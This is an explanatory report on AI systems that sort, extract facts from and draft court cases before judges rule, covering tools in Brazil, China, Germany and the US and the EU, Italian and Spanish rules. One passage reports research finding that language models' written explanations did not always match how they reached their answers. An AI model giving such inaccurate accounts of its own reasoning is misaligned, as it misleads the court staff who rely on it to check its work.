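# AI that sorts and drafts court cases before judges decide: how it works, what it saves and what it risks

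## What it means for a machine to process a case before the judge

Courts in several countries now let artificial intelligence (AI) work on a case before a judge looks at it. In this first pass, the software may put the case in a queue, pull dates and amounts out of the filings, estimate a risk, or draft the ruling. In the judge's review that follows, a judge, or a staff member acting for one, checks the result and decides. Ferrari, Narang and Chien (2025) compared three countries in *JudgeGPT* and found that courts in Brazil and China were far along with such systems, while courts in the United States had moved more cautiously, mostly through local pilots.

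### One debt claim, from filing to signature

Take a claim for an unpaid credit card balance in Los Angeles. The bank wrote the account off years ago and sold it to a debt buyer, a firm that buys old debts and tries to collect them. The debt buyer files a complaint. California law requires it to state the balance at write-off, the date of the last payment and every later owner of the debt. The cardholder never answers, which is usual. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports that defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases in the county's Superior Court.

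The debt buyer then asks for a default judgment, a ruling for the plaintiff because the defendant did not respond. If the judge grants it, the debt buyer can try to collect from the cardholder's wages. Nobody is there to argue that the debt is too old or that the amount is wrong, so the court has to find such faults itself. In Los Angeles, staff lawyers called research attorneys check each request against more than a dozen legal requirements before the judge rules on it. They receive as many as 30,000 requests a year. Worledge and colleagues estimate that the attorneys spend about four minutes on each, and the files in the team's sample were about 55 pages long. At that rate, 30,000 requests take 2,000 hours, or roughly one person's working year.

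When a machine processes the case before the attorney, it turns the scanned pages into text, finds the passages that bear on each requirement, and marks the requirement satisfied or not satisfied, quoting the passage that supports the mark. Suppose the last payment was in March 2019 and the debt buyer sued in June 2024. The time limit is four years, so the machine flags the case. The attorney opens the quoted page, confirms the date and advises refusal, and the judge refuses. If the machine had misread the date and marked the claim as timely, the attorney might well have moved on, and the judge would probably have signed.

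Worledge and colleagues built a tool of this kind with the court's judges and attorneys. So far they have tested it on law students, and a year-long study inside the court is still being planned. Stanford's Rhode Center, which runs the partnership with the court, says the tool should "augment, not replace" human review.

### Four kinds of output

A first pass can end in a category, a set of extracted facts, a score or recommendation, or a draft ruling.

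A machine that only assigns a case to a category, a queue or a judge is sorting. Sorting does not propose an outcome, but it determines how much attention a case gets. A court may send cases that look simple to a quick track with a short review, and the rest to a full track with a thorough one. A case that looks simple but has a hidden defect then gets the short review.

Extracted facts include the date of last payment or the amount owed, ideally with the page they came from. A recommendation proposes an answer, such as "not satisfied" for one legal requirement. In criminal courts, the usual form is a risk score, a number or category that predicts whether a person will miss a court date or reoffend. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) explains that a formula turns recorded facts such as age and criminal history into a probability, say a 65% chance of reoffending, and somebody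 then has to choose the cut-off for "high risk". Most of the formulas in use are fairly old-fashioned statistics. More data will not settle where the cut-off should be, because that is a value judgment about which mistakes a court would rather make.

A draft ruling is a machine-written text of the decision, which the judge may edit, adopt or reject. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) reported that a judge in Kunshan produced more than 70% of a judgment draft with one click after the hearing.

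Some of these outputs are easier for a judge to check than others. An attorney can compare an extracted date with the page in seconds, but there is no record to check for a prediction about whether a defendant will miss a hearing next month. A draft ruling can have every fact right and still contain bad reasoning, and finding the problem may take as long as writing the ruling would have.

Two types of software do most of this work. A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, usually after training on examples that people have labelled. A large language model is an AI system that is trained on text and can read, summarise and write documents. A court can also use a language model as a classifier by asking it for a yes or no, which is how the Los Angeles tool works.

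### Why courts divide the work

The plainest reason is volume. Brazil's courts took in 39.4 million new cases in 2024 and had 18,748 judges, according to CNJ's *Justiça em Números 2025* (2025), the statistical report of the National Council of Justice, which oversees them. That is 2,103 new cases per judge, about nine for every working day, against 249 a year in Europe. Another 80.6 million cases were pending at the end of the year. Nor is hiring closing the gap. New cases rose by 61% between 2009 and 2025 while the number of judges rose by 18%, on figures from a legal yearbook that Campos (2026), in *Morosidade é desafio para o Judiciário*, reports. (The yearbook counts fewer judges than the council does, so the growth rates are more useful than the totals.)

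In Shenzhen, China, 1,173 judges handle over 700,000 cases a year, or nearly 600 each (Chinese Academy of Engineering, 2025).

American state courts handle roughly 70 million cases a year, according to the *Annual Report 2025* of the National Center for State Courts (NCSC), which collects their statistics. Debt cases are growing fast. In the dozen states and territories with figures, lawsuits by sellers and creditors rose from about 86,000 in 2022 to more than 234,000 in 2025, according to preliminary data in NCSC's *Early data signals increased civil filings, decreased clearance rates in 2025*. Filing has also become cheap. David Freeman Engstrom, a Stanford law professor who worked on the Los Angeles tool, says in The New York Times' *It’s Easier Than Ever for Debt Collectors to Take Consumers to Court* (2026) that technology lets debt buyers profit from smaller balances than before. Plaintiffs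 have already automated their side of the work, but courts still read the filings by hand.

Some courts may hardly read debt cases before deciding them. *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (Pew Charitable Trusts, 2026) reports that fewer than 4% of people sued for debt have a lawyer. Research from California, Connecticut and Minnesota suggests that courts there may be granting judgments without merit, even though the law requires documents. The Rhode Center regards the Los Angeles court as a national leader simply because its staff check the requests for judgment.

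The other reason is repetition. Ferrari, a federal judge in Brazil, and colleagues describe judges who spend hours on pleadings that run to hundreds of pages and differ in only a few details, then write nearly the same judgment again and again. The description comes from IBM, which sells systems to courts, but few trial judges would dispute it.

### Clerks, staff attorneys and the petition pool

Judges relied on staff to review cases first long before AI. An American judge usually has law clerks, often recent graduates, who read the filings and write a memorandum with the facts, the arguments and, in many chambers, a suggested result. In the 1970s the federal courts of appeals began to hire central staff attorneys, who work for the whole court. They sort incoming appeals, pick out those that seem to need no oral argument, and in routine appeals often draft a decision for the three judges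 on the panel.

The US Supreme Court has gone furthest. It receives thousands of petitions a year and agrees to hear a few dozen cases. Since 1972 most of the justices have pooled their clerks to handle the petitions. One clerk reads each petition and writes a memorandum recommending that the Court grant or deny it, which goes to every justice in the pool. Critics have always complained that when that clerk overlooks a point, every chamber in the pool misses it. Justice John Paul Stevens stayed out of the pool and had his own clerks screen the petitions, and Justice Samuel Alito left it in 2008.

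Judges in busy courts stopped reading everything decades ago, so it is not much of an objection to AI that judges who use it will not read everything either. Whether a clerk or a program prepares the case, the judge relies on a selection of the material, and this saves time only if the judge does not redo the work. In both cases, the judge will not see a fact that the memorandum leaves out.

The first change is scale. Human screeners are scarce, so Los Angeles can spare only four minutes per request and many courts can spare none. A machine can go through all 55 pages of every file.

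A model's errors can also spread further than a clerk's. A research attorney who misunderstands the time limit gets it wrong in the cases on one desk until a colleague notices, but a model with the same misunderstanding gets it wrong in all 30,000. The mistakes of many clerks partly cancel out, while one model's mistakes accumulate in the same type of case and perhaps against the same type of defendant. However, a repeated error is easier to correct than people's scattered mistakes, because it leaves a pattern that an auditor can find, and one repair then fixes it everywhere.

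A staff attorney also has professional duties, while a program has no duty to anyone. The attorney has a supervisor, a reputation with the judge and a licence to lose, and can tell the judge that a file looks odd even if it passes every check. A program can give reasons when asked, but Worledge and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models' written explanations did not always match the process behind their answers. Their tool therefore quotes the case file, so that the attorney can check the evidence and ignore the model's explanation.

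### How a first pass goes wrong

A machine that screens cases can make two kinds of mistake. A missed case needed full review but went to the quick track. A false flag is a sound or simple case that the machine marked for full review. Suppose 1,000 default requests arrive and 40 of them have a defect that should bar judgment altogether. (The proportion is realistic: Worledge and colleagues found such defects in 4% of the granted judgments they audited.) The machine flags 100 requests, with this invented result:

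| | Serious defect | No serious defect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged for full track | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Left on quick track | 10 | 890 | 900 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged cases that were actually defective, here 30 out of 100, or 30%. Recall is the share of defective cases that the machine flagged, here 30 out of 40, or 75%. The 10 defective cases it did not flag are called missed cases, and the 70 cases it flagged wrongly are called false flags.

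Accuracy, the share of all cases the machine got right, is a poor guide here. This machine was right in 920 of 1,000 cases, but one that never flagged anything would have been right in 960 and caught no defects. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi similarly note that where fewer than 5% of people reoffend, a model that always predicts "no" is more than 95% accurate.

Flagging more readily raises recall but usually lowers precision. A missed case can do more harm than a false flag, since it may lose somebody a quarter of their wages, while a false flag takes up a few minutes of an attorney's time. Missed cases are also harder to discover, because they end up on the track that people check least. But a reviewer who finds that seven flags in ten are groundless may stop checking flagged cases carefully.

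Three terms describe how a machine's output can mislead the person reviewing it. Anchoring is the pull of a first number or proposal on a later judgment, even when it deserves little weight. It can affect even a judge who reads the whole file carefully. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Over-reliance is the harm that can follow, when a person accepts a wrong recommendation but would have been right without it. To measure it, researchers need to know how people do without the machine. Judges can also reject good advice. A decision that departs from the machine's recommendation is called an override. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report high override rates among judges who receive risk scores, but little evidence on when overrides help.

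Testing the machine alone is therefore not enough for a court to decide whether to use it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate how well the machine predicts, whether it predicts better than a judge, and whether judges decide better with its advice. A tool can do well on the first two without improving judges' decisions, because judges ignore it or follow it in the wrong cases.

### Where the saved time comes from

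Suppose the court does get faster. Does the saved time come from work that did not need a judge, or from judging itself?

Finding a date on page 37 of a scanned file is clerical work, and nobody loses anything if software does it well. Other items on the same checklist are less clerical than they look. California requires a sworn declaration from someone with personal knowledge of the business records, and how strictly to read the rules on such evidence is a legal question. Worledge and colleagues report that several Los Angeles judges are considering a stricter reading, although it would mean more manual review. A program that checks this item applies the same reading of the rules to every case until someone changes it.

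Judges may not have been really judging these cases even before AI was involved. The law students whom the Stanford team trained to examine the files took 14.1 minutes per case on average, while the real-world check took four. A decent first pass by AI might therefore add scrutiny that the court never had time for.

It is hardest to tell how much the machine influenced a judge's decision when it drafts the ruling. The judge in Kunshan told CGTN that the language of the draft still needed human refinement but that the reasoning and outcome were "highly satisfactory". She may have decided the case at the hearing and used the machine only to save typing, or the draft may have shaped part of her decision. The edited ruling could look the same either way, and a court's caseload totals don't show the difference. By the court's own count, Shenzhen's judges handled an average of 744 cases each in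 2025, 249 more than the year before (Zheng, 2026). The court credits the increase to its AI system. To know whether the higher caseload led to more wrong rulings, one would have to know how often the machine was wrong and how often the judges noticed.

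## Choosing which work the machine does first

How often judges notice the machine's mistakes depends a good deal on which work the court gives it, but courts don't always choose with that in mind. In emails about a test of an AI tool in Riverside County, California, the founder of the company behind it suggested that the court list the motions "that generate the most pain", according to CalMatters' *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk* (2026). A court executive named disputes over discovery (the exchange of evidence before trial) and attorney fees. For criminal cases, the court suggested those with the most paperwork, such as prisoners' challenges to death sentences.

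A good first task is one where a person can spot a mistake in a minute or two, and where a mistake that slips through does little damage. Huge case files are less suitable because they are hard to check. If the software overlooks one page in a record of several thousand, an attorney may have to read the whole record to find out.

The options below are listed in rough order of their influence on a case's outcome, from least to most. The order is only rough because the same software can slightly affect the outcome or practically decide it, depending on how the court uses the output.

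### Sorting appeals by theme

Brazil's Supreme Court takes an appeal on a constitutional question only if the question has "general repercussion", meaning that it matters to more people than the two parties. The court calls these questions themes and keeps a numbered list of them, which now has more than a thousand entries. Once the court has settled a theme, lower courts have to follow the answer, so a new appeal on the same question can go back to the court it came from. Someone first has to read the appeal and find the theme.

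The court and the University of Brasília built a system called Victor to do the matching. Victor turns the pages of the appeal into text, picks out the main documents in the file and puts them in order. A classifier compares the text with the themes it learned from past appeals and suggests a match, or returns "inconclusive" if its confidence is low. A civil servant makes the final decision either way. Ferrari and colleagues report that the developers trained Victor on 28 themes, the ones with enough past decisions to learn from.

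Victor's main advantage is that its answers are quick to check. The civil servant reads the question in the appeal and the theme, and sees whether they are the same question. The "inconclusive" answer also helps, because a classifier without one has to assign every appeal to a category, including appeals unlike anything in its training data.

The best-known claim about Victor is that it cut the first analysis of an appeal from 40 minutes to a few seconds. The claim appears in a summary of Ferari and Becker (2020), in *Victor*. IRCAI's *Victor*, an entry in a catalogue of public-sector AI, puts the new time at about five seconds. But this compares a person's working time with a program's running time, and omits the time a civil servant spends checking the result. If the civil servant needs ten minutes to confirm a match, the court saves 30 minutes on that appeal. If the result is inconclusive,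 the court may save little more than the time it takes to put the file in order.

Victor still seems to be in use. Barroso and Mello (2025), in *Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário*, describe it in the present tense as one of four AI tools that the court has developed and put into operation. Barroso, who was the court's president until 2025, was in a good position to know. Their description gives no figures on how many appeals Victor sorts or how often staff correct it, so it is hard to tell how much of the work it does.

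Sorting errors are often harmless. If a court's software puts a contract dispute in the wrong queue, the clerk sends it on and the parties lose a few days. Victor also only assigns categories, but its errors matter more because a category can decide an appeal. Barroso and Mello explain that the court can reject an appeal and send it back when a binding precedent already covers its theme. Suppose a pensioner's appeal concerns a benefit rule that resembles a settled theme but differs from it in one respect. Victor suggests the settled theme, the civil servant agrees after a quick look, and the court sends the appeal back. The lower court then applies a precedent on a different question from the one the pensioner raised.

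### Grouping similar cases

Clustering software, unlike a classifier, needs no list of categories. It compares the recorded features of many cases and groups similar ones.

The US Social Security Administration (SSA) tried this on appeals over disability benefits. The SSA is an agency, not a court, but about 1,500 administrative law judges hold hearings there, and claimants who lose can go to its Appeals Council. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) describes the problem the staff wanted to solve. A reviewer who goes from a back injury to a psychiatric disorder to a dispute over past work has to look up new rules each time. If similar appeals arrived together, the reviewer could look up the rules once.

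The Appeals Council already had data to work with, because its analysts had been recording their work in an electronic questionnaire that followed the agency's rules step by step, with a decision tree covering about 2,000 types of decision. Data scientists used these records, along with data from the hearing offices, to train algorithms that sorted the pending appeals into small batches. The same employees then handled the same appeals in the usual way, but in a different order. The agency had read federal law as forbidding special units for particular types of case, so it could not send all the back-injury cases to one team.

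The project ran only for a limited time. Glaze and colleagues write that it "appeared to reduce processing time" and the need to redo faulty cases. They give no figures, and two of the four had worked at the agency, so the evidence is encouraging but fairly weak. The design carries very little risk. If the software puts a case in the wrong batch, the reviewer sees at once that it doesn't belong and handles it like any other case. The one danger I would expect from the design itself is that someone who has just refused nine similar appeals may read the tenth less carefully.

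The agency also tried ordering its queue by likely result. A simple statistical model estimated each claimant's chance of winning from the recorded data, and staff generally took the likeliest winners first. Speed matters in these cases because nearly 110,000 applicants died between 2008 and 2019 before they received a final decision. The model marked far too many cases as likely wins. It marked 10%, but only 2.5% to 3% of claimants won in full, so at least seven in ten of the marked cases could not have been full wins. But a false prediction only moved one claim up the queue and made others wait a little longer. The agency did not show the predictions to the people deciding the cases, so as not to prejudice them, since showing them would have turned the predictions into recommendations.

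Brazilian courts group cases in a way that affects the outcome more. The Superior Court of Justice, the highest court for non-constitutional questions, has a system called Athos that clusters appeals raising similar legal questions. The court can then settle the question once, in a decision that binds the other cases. Ferrari and colleagues report that the court used Athos for 40% of the new recurring questions it recognised in 2020 and 2021. The Supreme Court's VictorIA, which dates from 2023, serves a similar purpose. Deciding one case instead of 5,000 saves far more time than reordering a queue. But a case placed in the wrong group may be decided on a legal question it didn't raise, as with a wrong match by Victor.

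### Extracting facts and assembling standard text

Claims against airlines are among the most repetitive lawsuits. European law entitles passengers to a sum fixed by flight distance after a long delay, unless the airline can blame extraordinary circumstances such as a storm. Germany's largest airport is in Frankfurt, so the Frankfurt Local Court receives thousands of these claims a year.

Its judges tested Frauke, a tool that IBM developed with the justice ministry of the state of Hesse. Frauke extracts details such as the flight number and the length of the delay from the filings. The judge decides who wins and chooses from standard passages based on earlier judgments, and the software combines them with the flight details.

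Another IBM system, OLGA, helps the Higher Regional Court in Stuttgart sort appeals. The court faced a flood of them from owners of diesel cars who accused manufacturers of cheating on emissions tests. OLGA extracts features such as the car model and engine type from the lower court's judgment and the parties' briefs. A judge can then call up all the appeals about the same engine and deal with them together, reusing the passages that fit.

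Both tools leave the choice of result to the judge. Missing facts are a bigger problem than errors such as a wrong flight number, which are easy to spot. Suppose a passenger argues that the storm had cleared two hours before departure and that other airlines were flying. If the software has a field for "bad weather" but none for "other flights departed", the judge may pick the standard passage on storms and issue a judgment that reads well but never answers the argument.

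Ferrari and colleagues repeat a claim by IBM that some court systems can cut processing time by more than half. Without a comparison between similar cases handled with and without the software, the vendor's figure is weak evidence of time saved.

Software can also extract facts from a person's draft decision to check the draft. The SSA does this with a tool called Insight. An administrative law judge gives instructions, a staff writer drafts the decision, and Insight then compares the draft's findings with the agency's rules and records. It looks for roughly 30 kinds of problem. If the draft applies a rule for claimants of a certain age, for example, Insight can look up the claimant's date of birth. The Social Security Administration (2024) says Insight is meant to let staff fix these problems before the case moves on.

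Insight does not suggest a result or remedy for the judge to follow. If it misses an error, the draft is no worse than before, unless the writer has stopped checking. The appeals staff have had the tool since 2017 and the hearing offices since 2018. In the agency's internal studies, the tool was associated with better drafts and faster work, but Glaze and colleagues say formal evaluations of its effect on accuracy have been limited. A tool like this seems like one of the best places to start for a court nervous about AI, though it cannot save as much time as software that writes the draft.

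### Summaries and tentative rulings

In California's civil courts, a judge often issues a tentative ruling before the hearing on a motion. The parties can accept it or argue at the hearing that it is wrong. In February 2026 the Los Angeles County Superior Court began testing Learned Hand, an "AI clerk" from a company of the same name, which can help write these rulings.

Six civil judges in Los Angeles County and their research attorneys have access to the tool. The court's executive officer told CalMatters that they use it mainly to research the law, summarise motions and help draft tentative rulings. KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026) reports that it can condense hundreds of pages of filings. The tool combines language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the court is paying about $314,000 for it. In Riverside, seven attorneys use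 the tool under a $10,000 contract, mainly for research memos. Riverside does not use it for tentative rulings. Elsewhere in the state, about a dozen of the 51 courts that answered CalMatters' requests said they were using AI products from LexisNexis, Thomson Reuters or Microsoft.

A summary is harder to check than an extracted date, because the only sure way to find what it left out is to read the filings. In practice the attorney will read some of them and rely on the summary for the rest.

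A tentative ruling adds a proposed result, which the parties can challenge before it becomes final. If the software has ignored the plaintiff's best argument, the plaintiff's lawyer has a strong incentive to point that out at the hearing. This makes a civil motion with lawyers on both sides a fairly good place to test machine drafting. The safeguard works much less well when one side has no lawyer, or when the judge has become reluctant to change the draft.

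Those conditions matter because Los Angeles may go further. The contract includes a plan to test the tool in the criminal, family and probate divisions. The plan covers motions to suppress evidence and motions by people already convicted. At a lunch for judges in March, two judges who lead the criminal branch said the tool could one day help with petitions under California's Racial Justice Act, which allows people to challenge a conviction or sentence as racially biased. Prisoners file these petitions themselves, and a court appoints a lawyer only if it finds merit in the petition. A machine-written draft that recommended denial would therefore reach the judge before anyone had argued the prisoner's side. One judge who attended worried that courts would "get stuck to that initial analysis", an effect known as anchoring. The court says it has not begun any such use, and the company's founder,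 Shlomo Klapper, says a tool for these petitions would first need testing for bias.

Klapper argues that a machine's bias is at least testable, unlike a judge's. The argument has some merit, since a tester can run the same motion through the software twice, changing only the party's race. But as of May 2026 the company had not published the results of its tests for bias and accuracy.

The court has also described the pilot in two different ways. Its executive officer spoke of judges using the tool in their work, while a spokesperson said that the court is testing it on motions judges have already decided and is "several months, if not years" from implementing such a tool. The contract also permits tests on live cases. Decided motions are a sensible place to begin, because nobody's case is at stake and the court can compare the draft with the judge's ruling. A draft that agrees with the judge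 may still be wrong, but the disagreements would be worth reading.

### Drafting across the whole procedure

Shenzhen's courts have gone much further than a pilot. Zheng (2026) reports in *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* that the city's system covers 85 procedures in civil, administrative and criminal cases, from filing and review to holding hearings and preparing documents. The Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court built the system in 2024 around language models adapted to legal work, and courts in dozens more Chinese cities are to adopt it.

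The Shenzhen Institute of Big Data, the court's research partner, says in its *Application Guidelines for "Agent Technology" in the Judicial Field* that the system has assisted in over 600,000 cases. That number is hard to interpret because "assisted" could mean anything from checking a form to writing most of the judgment. The system now consists of several cooperating agents, which are AI programs that can plan and carry out a task in many steps.

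Automating the whole procedure saves people from entering the same facts again at each stage, but it also carries errors from one stage into the next. If a case passes through five automated steps, each right 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, about 10% of cases will contain at least one error. A wrong date from the filing stage may turn up in the summary, the list of disputed issues and the draft. The agreement among these three documents then looks like confirmation to the judge, even though they all took the date from the same source.

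The institute's guidelines, which it released with the court and a Tsinghua University institute, warn of some of these dangers, including that agents may misunderstand instructions or depart from legal procedure. They forbid courts to give agents the power to decide or approve cases, use data that has not been cleaned and anonymised, run uncertified components, or switch off safety controls. A judge must therefore still make the decision, but the ban on delegation does not settle the harder question of how much of a draft the judge must work through before signing it.

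CGTN's *How China leverages technology to empower the judiciary in the digital age* describes a dispute involving a property management company at the Kunshan court, near Shanghai. Before the judgment stage, the software sorted the files, summarised the elements of the case and highlighted the main legal questions, including whether the company had met its duty to keep the property safe. The judge generated a draft with one click after the hearing.

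The software wrote more than 70% of the draft, but much of a judgment consists of names, procedural history, the parties' claims and quotations from statutes, and software can fill in most of this without deciding anything. The draft evidently also included reasoning and an outcome, since the judge was satisfied with both. The list of legal questions may have influenced the case more than the draft did, because a judge who goes into a hearing with that list will probably ask about the items on it and may not think to ask about one that is missing. All of this comes from one judge's account on state television, and nobody seems to have measured how drafts in Kunshan affect results.

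How much a draft or recommendation influences a judge also depends on what happens when the judge disagrees. Ferrari and colleagues describe a national Chinese system, FaXin, that alerts supervisors when a decision differs from its recommendation, and the record counts in the judge's performance review. Because departing from a recommendation is risky under such rules, a judge might follow one that looks slightly wrong. The judge's later decisions also become training data for the system, which makes a shared mistake harder to detect.

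Brazil's Supreme Court launched MarIA, a system that writes case reports and summaries, in 2024. It also built a function that proposes a draft decision, but Barroso, as the court's president, decided not to release it for now. He and Mello explain that he thought the idea was not mature enough and lacked a rigorous code of ethics, but they expect such use to become inevitable. Other Brazilian courts already have systems that draft decisions. The state court in Rio de Janeiro has ASSIS, which works from the case file and earlier rulings, and the Superior Court of Justice has Logos.

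### How many American federal judges use AI

Researchers at Northwestern University, with the federal judge Xavier Rodriguez, surveyed a sample of 502 federal judges, of whom 112 responded, and published the results in March 2026. Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says* reports that 60% of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, and about 38% had never used one.

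Regular use was much rarer. Only 17% used AI every week, and 5%, about six judges, used it every day. The most common main use was legal research, at 30%, followed by reviewing documents, at 15.5%. Fewer than 5% mainly used it to draft and edit documents or to inform a decision. The typical federal judge who uses AI seems to use it occasionally to look up the law, which is a much more limited use than in Shenzhen.

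The survey's obvious weakness is that 78% of the sample did not answer. Judges interested in AI may have been more willing to respond, which would make the 60% figure too high, but heavy users may also prefer not to disclose their use. The answers on rules inside chambers are perhaps more useful. One in three judges permits or encourages staff to use AI, while 20% forbid it and nearly 18% discourage it. Yet 45% said their court administration had not provided any training. A judge who never uses AI may still receive a memo that a clerk wrote with its help.

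### Comparing the options

Ferrari and colleagues rank spotting a lawsuit filed too late as low-risk, classifying cases and recommending the applicable law as moderate-risk, and finding similar cases to use as models for a ruling as high-risk. This ranking makes sense when both sides take part, because a defendant's lawyer will point out a missed deadline. When a debt claim goes unanswered, nobody will point it out, so spotting late filings becomes a much riskier task.

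Nobody has tested all these tasks side by side, so the ratings below are rough judgments. They assume that a person checks the output with ordinary care and little time.

| Task | Ease of checking | Influence on the outcome | Harm if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouping appeals into batches (Social Security) | Easy: a misplaced case stands out | Very small | A little lost time |
| Checking a person's draft (Insight) | Fairly easy: staff can compare an alert with the draft and the record | Small | A needless correction, or an error that stays in the draft |
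| Sorting appeals by theme (Victor) | Fairly easy: compare the appeal with one theme | Small if it only sets the queue, large if a match ends the appeal | The appellant gets the answer to a different question |
| Grouping appeals for one lead decision (Athos, VictorIA) | Moderate: someone must compare the legal questions | Large for every case in the group | A precedent decides a case that it does not fit |
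| Extracting facts (Frauke, OLGA) | Easy for a wrong date, hard for a missing fact | Moderate | A wrong amount, or the wrong winner |
| Assembling standard text (Frauke) | Fairly easy if the judge knows the passages | Moderate: the judge chooses the result first | The judgment ignores an unusual argument |
| Summarising motions (Learned Hand) | Hard: finding an omission means reading the filings | Moderate to large | The judge never considers an argument |
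| Drafting tentative rulings (Learned Hand) | Hard, though the parties can object | Large | A wrong ruling, especially against someone without a lawyer |
| Drafting judgments (Shenzhen, Kunshan) | Hard: the facts can be right and the reasoning wrong | Large | A wrong judgment that may stand unless someone appeals |

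## What the law lets the machine do

Before a court gives a task to a machine, it has to find out what the law allows and requires: whether the machine may propose an outcome, who must make the decision, whether anyone has to tell the parties, and whether they can contest what the machine did.

The legal form of the rules varies by country. The European Union's AI Act is a regulation that binds every member state, and Spain and Italy also have their own statutes. Brazilian courts follow a resolution of the National Council of Justice. China had no nationwide regulation on AI in court proceedings as of August 2025, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *China* (2025), so its courts work from guidance by the Supreme People's Court. In the United States, the best-known rule comes from a Wisconsin ruling on risk scores.

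### May the machine propose an outcome?

None of these rules forbids a machine from proposing a ruling. The AI Act classes such systems as high-risk, a category that includes AI meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a concrete set of facts. High-risk systems are legal, but they must meet requirements such as accuracy, risk management and human oversight.

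The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples for courts:

| Task | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Assigning cases by a judge's specialisation or workload | Outside the class |
| Transcribing hearings | Outside the class |
| Arranging evidence into a chronology | Outside the class, if the software draws no conclusions |
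| Labelling a claim as contract or inheritance | Exempt |
| Comparing a judge's finished draft with the file to find facts it hasn't addressed | Exempt, if the software suggests no answers |
| Recommending whether a claim is admissible | High-risk, apart from technical checks |
| Choosing precedents by analysing the facts | High-risk |
| Drafting small-claims rulings from templates | High-risk |

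The Commission could still change these examples. It notes in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Another example is a system like Frauke, the Frankfurt court's tool for airline claims. It extracts facts and groups similar claims, looks for earlier decisions, and suggests passages for the judgment. The extraction and grouping could be exempt if the software did nothing else. But the Commission assesses the system as a whole, so a vendor can't avoid the duties by selling it as three separate modules.

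The high-risk category for courts does not cover software that the parties use. A debt buyer may therefore draft thousands of claims with AI that is subject to none of the high-risk requirements, while the court's tool for checking those claims is subject to all of them.

Brazil takes a different approach to drafting. Ferrari and colleagues describe its Resolution 615/2025 as a risk-based scheme similar to the AI Act. It bans some uses, such as predicting reoffending from personality traits. Software that writes supporting text for a ruling is low-risk if the judge supervises the work and settles the final version, but software that reaches its own conclusions about how the law applies to the facts is high-risk. That distinction is hard to apply to a language model, which may do both in the same paragraph. In the EU, close supervision would not change a system's risk level, because the Commission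 classifies systems by their intended purpose, with or without a human reviewer.

In its 2022 opinions on regulating and strengthening judicial AI (*关于规范和加强人工智能司法应用的意见*), China's Supreme People's Court calls for software that helps write and check legal documents and supports rulings in every type of case.

### Two sorters and the exception for preparatory tasks

The exemptions in the table come from Article 6(3) of the AI Act. A system qualifies if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves finished human work, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human review, or does preparatory work for an assessment. The Commission reads these conditions narrowly because the system must not materially influence the decision. A system that profiles people, for example by evaluating their reliability or likely behaviour, can never qualify, so risk scores for defendants are not exempt.

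The Commission treats software that labels incoming claims by subject as exempt, because the labelling is both a narrow procedural task and preparatory work. If the same software also recommends whether the court should admit a claim, it loses the exemption, even if court staff review the recommendation.

A sorter that decides how long a judge looks at a case is harder to classify, and the draft contains no example of one. Its vendor could reasonably argue for an exemption because the software does not propose a winner, a judge still decides every case, and courts have always had to manage their workload. The Commission also treats assigning cases by workload as outside the high-risk class.

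The argument probably still fails. Under the draft, software does more than a narrow procedural task if it scores or ranks material, or labels it "useful" or "less useful" for the human assessment. A label that sends a case to the quick track seems to do the same. The European Commission also warns that assigning cases may be treated differently if the software judges whether a single judge or a panel should hear a case. That judgment is close to deciding how much scrutiny the case gets. The length of the review may well determine whether anyone finds a hidden defect in a debt claim.

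The sorting method matters because a system that predicts from the text which claims are simple is already assessing the case. A system that sends every claim below €1,000 to the quick track only applies a rule that people made and anyone can check.

A court could also turn an exempt sorter into a high-risk system without changing its code. It might install software that labels claims by subject, notice that claims labelled "unpaid credit card" are usually simple, and start sending them all to the quick track, so that the label determines how much scrutiny a claim gets. Under Article 25 of the Act, an organisation that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties, so the court might become legally responsible for software it bought from someone else.

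The provider assesses whether its own system is exempt and registers it in an EU database, without needing approval in advance. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July, removed the requirement to enter a short summary of the provider's reasons. A litigant who suspects that a quick-track sorter should not be exempt will now have less information to work with.

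### When the European duties begin

The July amendment also postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. For courts' systems, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated that month.

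Public authorities and their suppliers have until 2 August 2030 to comply for systems already in use by December 2027, unless the design of those systems changes significantly from that date, in which case the duties apply sooner. A court that installs a drafting tool in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years without meeting the high-risk requirements. Frequent updates may shorten that period, since a vendor that replaces the underlying language model could easily trigger the duties early.

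### Who has to make the decision?

Article 15 of Italy's Law 132/2025 is perhaps the broadest rule. It reserves for the judge every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and issuing the ruling, so it covers the steps towards a ruling as well as the result. A machine may find the date of the last payment in a file, but the judge has to decide whether the evidence proves that date.

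Article 57 of Spain's Royal Decree-law 6/2023 lets court software generate all or part of a document that may support a judicial decision. The software may do so only when the user wants a draft, and the user must be able to change the text freely and completely. The draft becomes a decision only after the judge, or another competent official, validates the final text and signs it. Letting judges choose when to request a draft helps against anchoring, because they can read the file first. But the article does not require this, and a judge with a full docket may ask for the draft first.

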